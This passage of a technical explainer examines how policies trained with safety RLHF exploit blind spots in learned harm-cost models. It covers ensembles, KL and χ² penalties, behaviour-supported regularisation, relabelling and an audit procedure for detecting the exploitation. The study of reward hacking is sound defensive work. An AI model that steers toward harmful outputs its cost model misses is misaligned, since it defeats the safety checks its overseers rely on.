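| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred without a KL penalty. But the best pessimistic policy was only 0.6 points better than the ordinary policy with a KL penalty, so the two safeguards worked about equally well on this task.

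Neither team tested cost models. A cost version of the second method would search for the responses with the lowest harm scores and raise those scores, while still fitting the safety labels. Refusals are common in safety data, so their labels should keep their scores low, while scores should rise for unfamiliar harmful responses that the model had missed. However, if annotators labelled a harmful style as safe, fitting those labels would preserve the error.

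Ensembles also have trouble catching errors that their models share. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same data from the same pretrained model, changing only the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. If five models each missed 10% of harmful responses independently, all five would miss only 0.001% of them, but if half of each model's misses were shared by all five, they would jointly miss 5%. Because the models agree on those responses, neither cautious rule raises the responses' scores, and training can still lead the policy to produce them often.

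A cautious ensemble can increase true harm. In the four-response example, suppose that taking the highest score adds 1 point to every response's score except that of the missed one, on which the models agree. At a threshold of −1, true harm rises from 0.40 to 0.49. Caution helps only if it raises the scores of missed responses more than those of safe ones.

HC-RLHF, from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, does apply caution to costs, but only to allow for the limited number of test prompts.

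### Limits on how far the policy moves

The KL penalty discourages rare responses, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Raising a response from 1% to 100% of the output produces a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6. With β = 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.46 points. For a response that starts at one in a million, the penalty is only 1.4 points, which a small advantage in harm score can offset.

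The χ² divergence charges much more. It is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, so making a 1% response certain costs 99, and making a one-in-a-million response certain costs almost a million. For small changes, (β/2) · χ² is close to β · KL. The optimal policy also changes form, to

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ · c(y) − ν)/β),

where ν is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's weight now grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. In the four-response example with β = 1, the results are:

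| Threshold | λ, KL | True harm, KL | λ, χ² | True harm, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| −3 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 22 | 0.50 |

With a cost threshold of −1, the χ² penalty removes most of the exploitation because the policy can meet the threshold with safe responses. At −3, it cannot, so λ climbs until harmful responses that the cost model misses make up half the output. Capping λ would prevent this but leave the threshold unmet.

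Wachi and colleagues use a χ² penalty to choose among responses that pass a safety filter. They clip the rewards to a range of width S and apply the formula above without the harm score. Let κ be the harmful share of accepted responses before any selection by reward. They prove that the harmful share afterwards is at most

κ + √((S/β) · κ · (1 − κ)),

however many responses the sampler draws. With κ = 2.5% and S/β = 4, the limit is 34%. Their proof also contains a sharper bound. No response's probability rises by a factor of more than 1 + S/β, so the harmful share cannot exceed κ · (1 + S/β), which is 12.5% here. This simpler bound is never worse when both are cut off at 100%.

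Both bounds start from κ, so the regularised sampler cannot make up for a filter that accepts many harmful responses. It can also be less safe than plain selection. With the Skywork reward model and 256 responses per prompt, the sampler returned a harmful response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. It made less use of Skywork's higher scores for safe responses, so its rate stayed near that of a single draw. With the Beaver reward model, which made plain selection less safe, the sampler's rate also stayed closer to that of a single draw.

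Distance from the reference policy is only a rough guide to where the cost model is accurate. Behaviour-supported regularisation, from Dai, Chen and colleagues, uses the reward model's training data instead. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in that data. If the policy produces a token that the data do not support, training assigns it the lowest possible value. A version for cost models would assign it the highest possible harm.

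The experiments used reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The method reached the highest gold score at all three reward-model sizes, and its score kept rising at KL divergences where the scores of policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to fall. Most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, still over-optimised. The experiments covered only rewards, not harm costs. The method also does nothing about a harmful style mislabelled "safe" in the data, because it counts that style's tokens as supported.

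### Labels for the policy's current responses

People have to see examples of a missed style to correct it, and exploitation makes those examples easy to find. In the four-response example, 100 random responses from the reference policy would contain about one missed response, while 100 from the policy at λ = 1 would contain about 59, all with the lowest score. A developer could train a disposable copy of the policy with a very high λ, have people label its lowest-scoring responses, retrain the cost model with those labels and then train the real policy. The new data should also include safe low-scoring responses to the same prompts, so that the cost model does not learn to raise the scores of refusals too.

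True harm after the next run depends on which policy that run starts from. Suppose the retrained cost model scores the missed style at +2. Training again at λ = 1 from the original reference policy gives a true harm of 0.03. If the exploited policy becomes the new reference, true harm is 0.18, because missed responses are already common under that policy and the KL penalty now discourages moving away from them.

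One round of retraining may not be enough. Suppose the new cost model still gives a score of −4 to a second missed style, which is a tenth as common as the first. If training restarts from the original reference policy, true harm is 0.15 at λ = 1 and 0.69 at λ = 2. A missed style ten times rarer needs a λ only 0.77 higher to reach the same odds against safe helpful answers. Relabelling therefore works best together with a moderate threshold.

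The best evidence that better harm labels help is the JailbreakBench comparison, in which changing only the cost model raised the share of safe responses from 57% to 71%. The new cost model also had a different design, so labels may not explain all of the gain. Safe RLHF's three rounds also do not isolate the effect of labels, because Dai and colleagues ran no comparison that kept the old cost model.

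### Monitoring a training run

A practical procedure for detecting exploitation would be:

1. Set aside a fixed set of audit prompts, including dangerous ones, and choose human labellers or an evaluator with errors unlike the cost model's.
2. At every update, log λ, β and any normalisation, the average harm score, and the variance of the scores among several responses to the same prompt.
3. At regular checkpoints, label a random sample of responses without showing the labellers the scores. Record the harmful share and the average scores of harmful and safe responses to the same prompts.
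4. Label the lowest-scoring responses separately and use them to retrain the cost model. Keep them out of the estimate of harm, since they are not a random sample.

The combination of these measurements indicates what is happening:

| λ | Average score | Variance within prompts | Audited harm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | Any | Falling | The penalty is removing harm that the cost model recognises |
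| Rising or level | Falling | Often falling | Rising | Exploitation outweighs the harm removed |
| Falling | Below the threshold | Any | High or rising | Missed responses are satisfying the constraint |
| Rising | Level, above the threshold | Near zero | Level | Few lower-scoring responses are left, so the threshold may be out of reach |
| Rising | Level, above the threshold | Large | Level | The policy is responding slowly, perhaps because of clipping or small steps |
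| Cycling | Cycling | Cycling | Peaks twice per cycle | Plain harm returns when λ is low and exploitation when it is high, so λ needs damping |

Variance alone is not enough to detect exploitation, because it can be low with or without it. In the four-response example, variance is 4.8 at λ = 0, 6.7 at λ = 0.5 and 0.3 at λ = 2, where almost every response is a missed one. Without missed responses, it would be 0.2 at λ = 2, where almost every response would be safe. A steady score also does not prove that quality is steady. When Dai, Chen and colleagues used a constraint to hold a learned reward near a chosen level, the gold score kept changing.

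The gap between the average scores of harmful and safe responses gives an earlier warning than the share of responses that are harmful. In the example, harmful responses score 4.9 points higher than safe ones at λ = 0 but only 0.9 points higher at λ = 0.5, although true harm is still falling. A developer who sees the gap shrink can stop λ from rising and start relabelling before harm increases.

If audited harm rises while the average score is still falling, the developer should stop training and return to the checkpoint with the least audited harm. In inference-time experiments, Khalaf and colleagues avoided the later decline in true reward by using known true rewards to choose the selection strength, but they did not test this during training. Sampling noise can look like a rise in harm. With 200 labels at each of two checkpoints and true harm near 40%, a difference has to be about 10 percentage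 points to exceed two standard errors.

When a developer picks the best of many checkpoints, its measured harm tends to be too low, because it was picked partly for happening to give few harmful responses in the test sample. Khalaf and colleagues describe a similar "winner's curse" in choosing responses by proxy reward. The chosen model therefore needs a final audit on new prompts. If labellers find no harmful responses in a random sample of 300, the developer can be 95% confident that they would judge fewer than about 1% of the model's responses to such prompts harmful.
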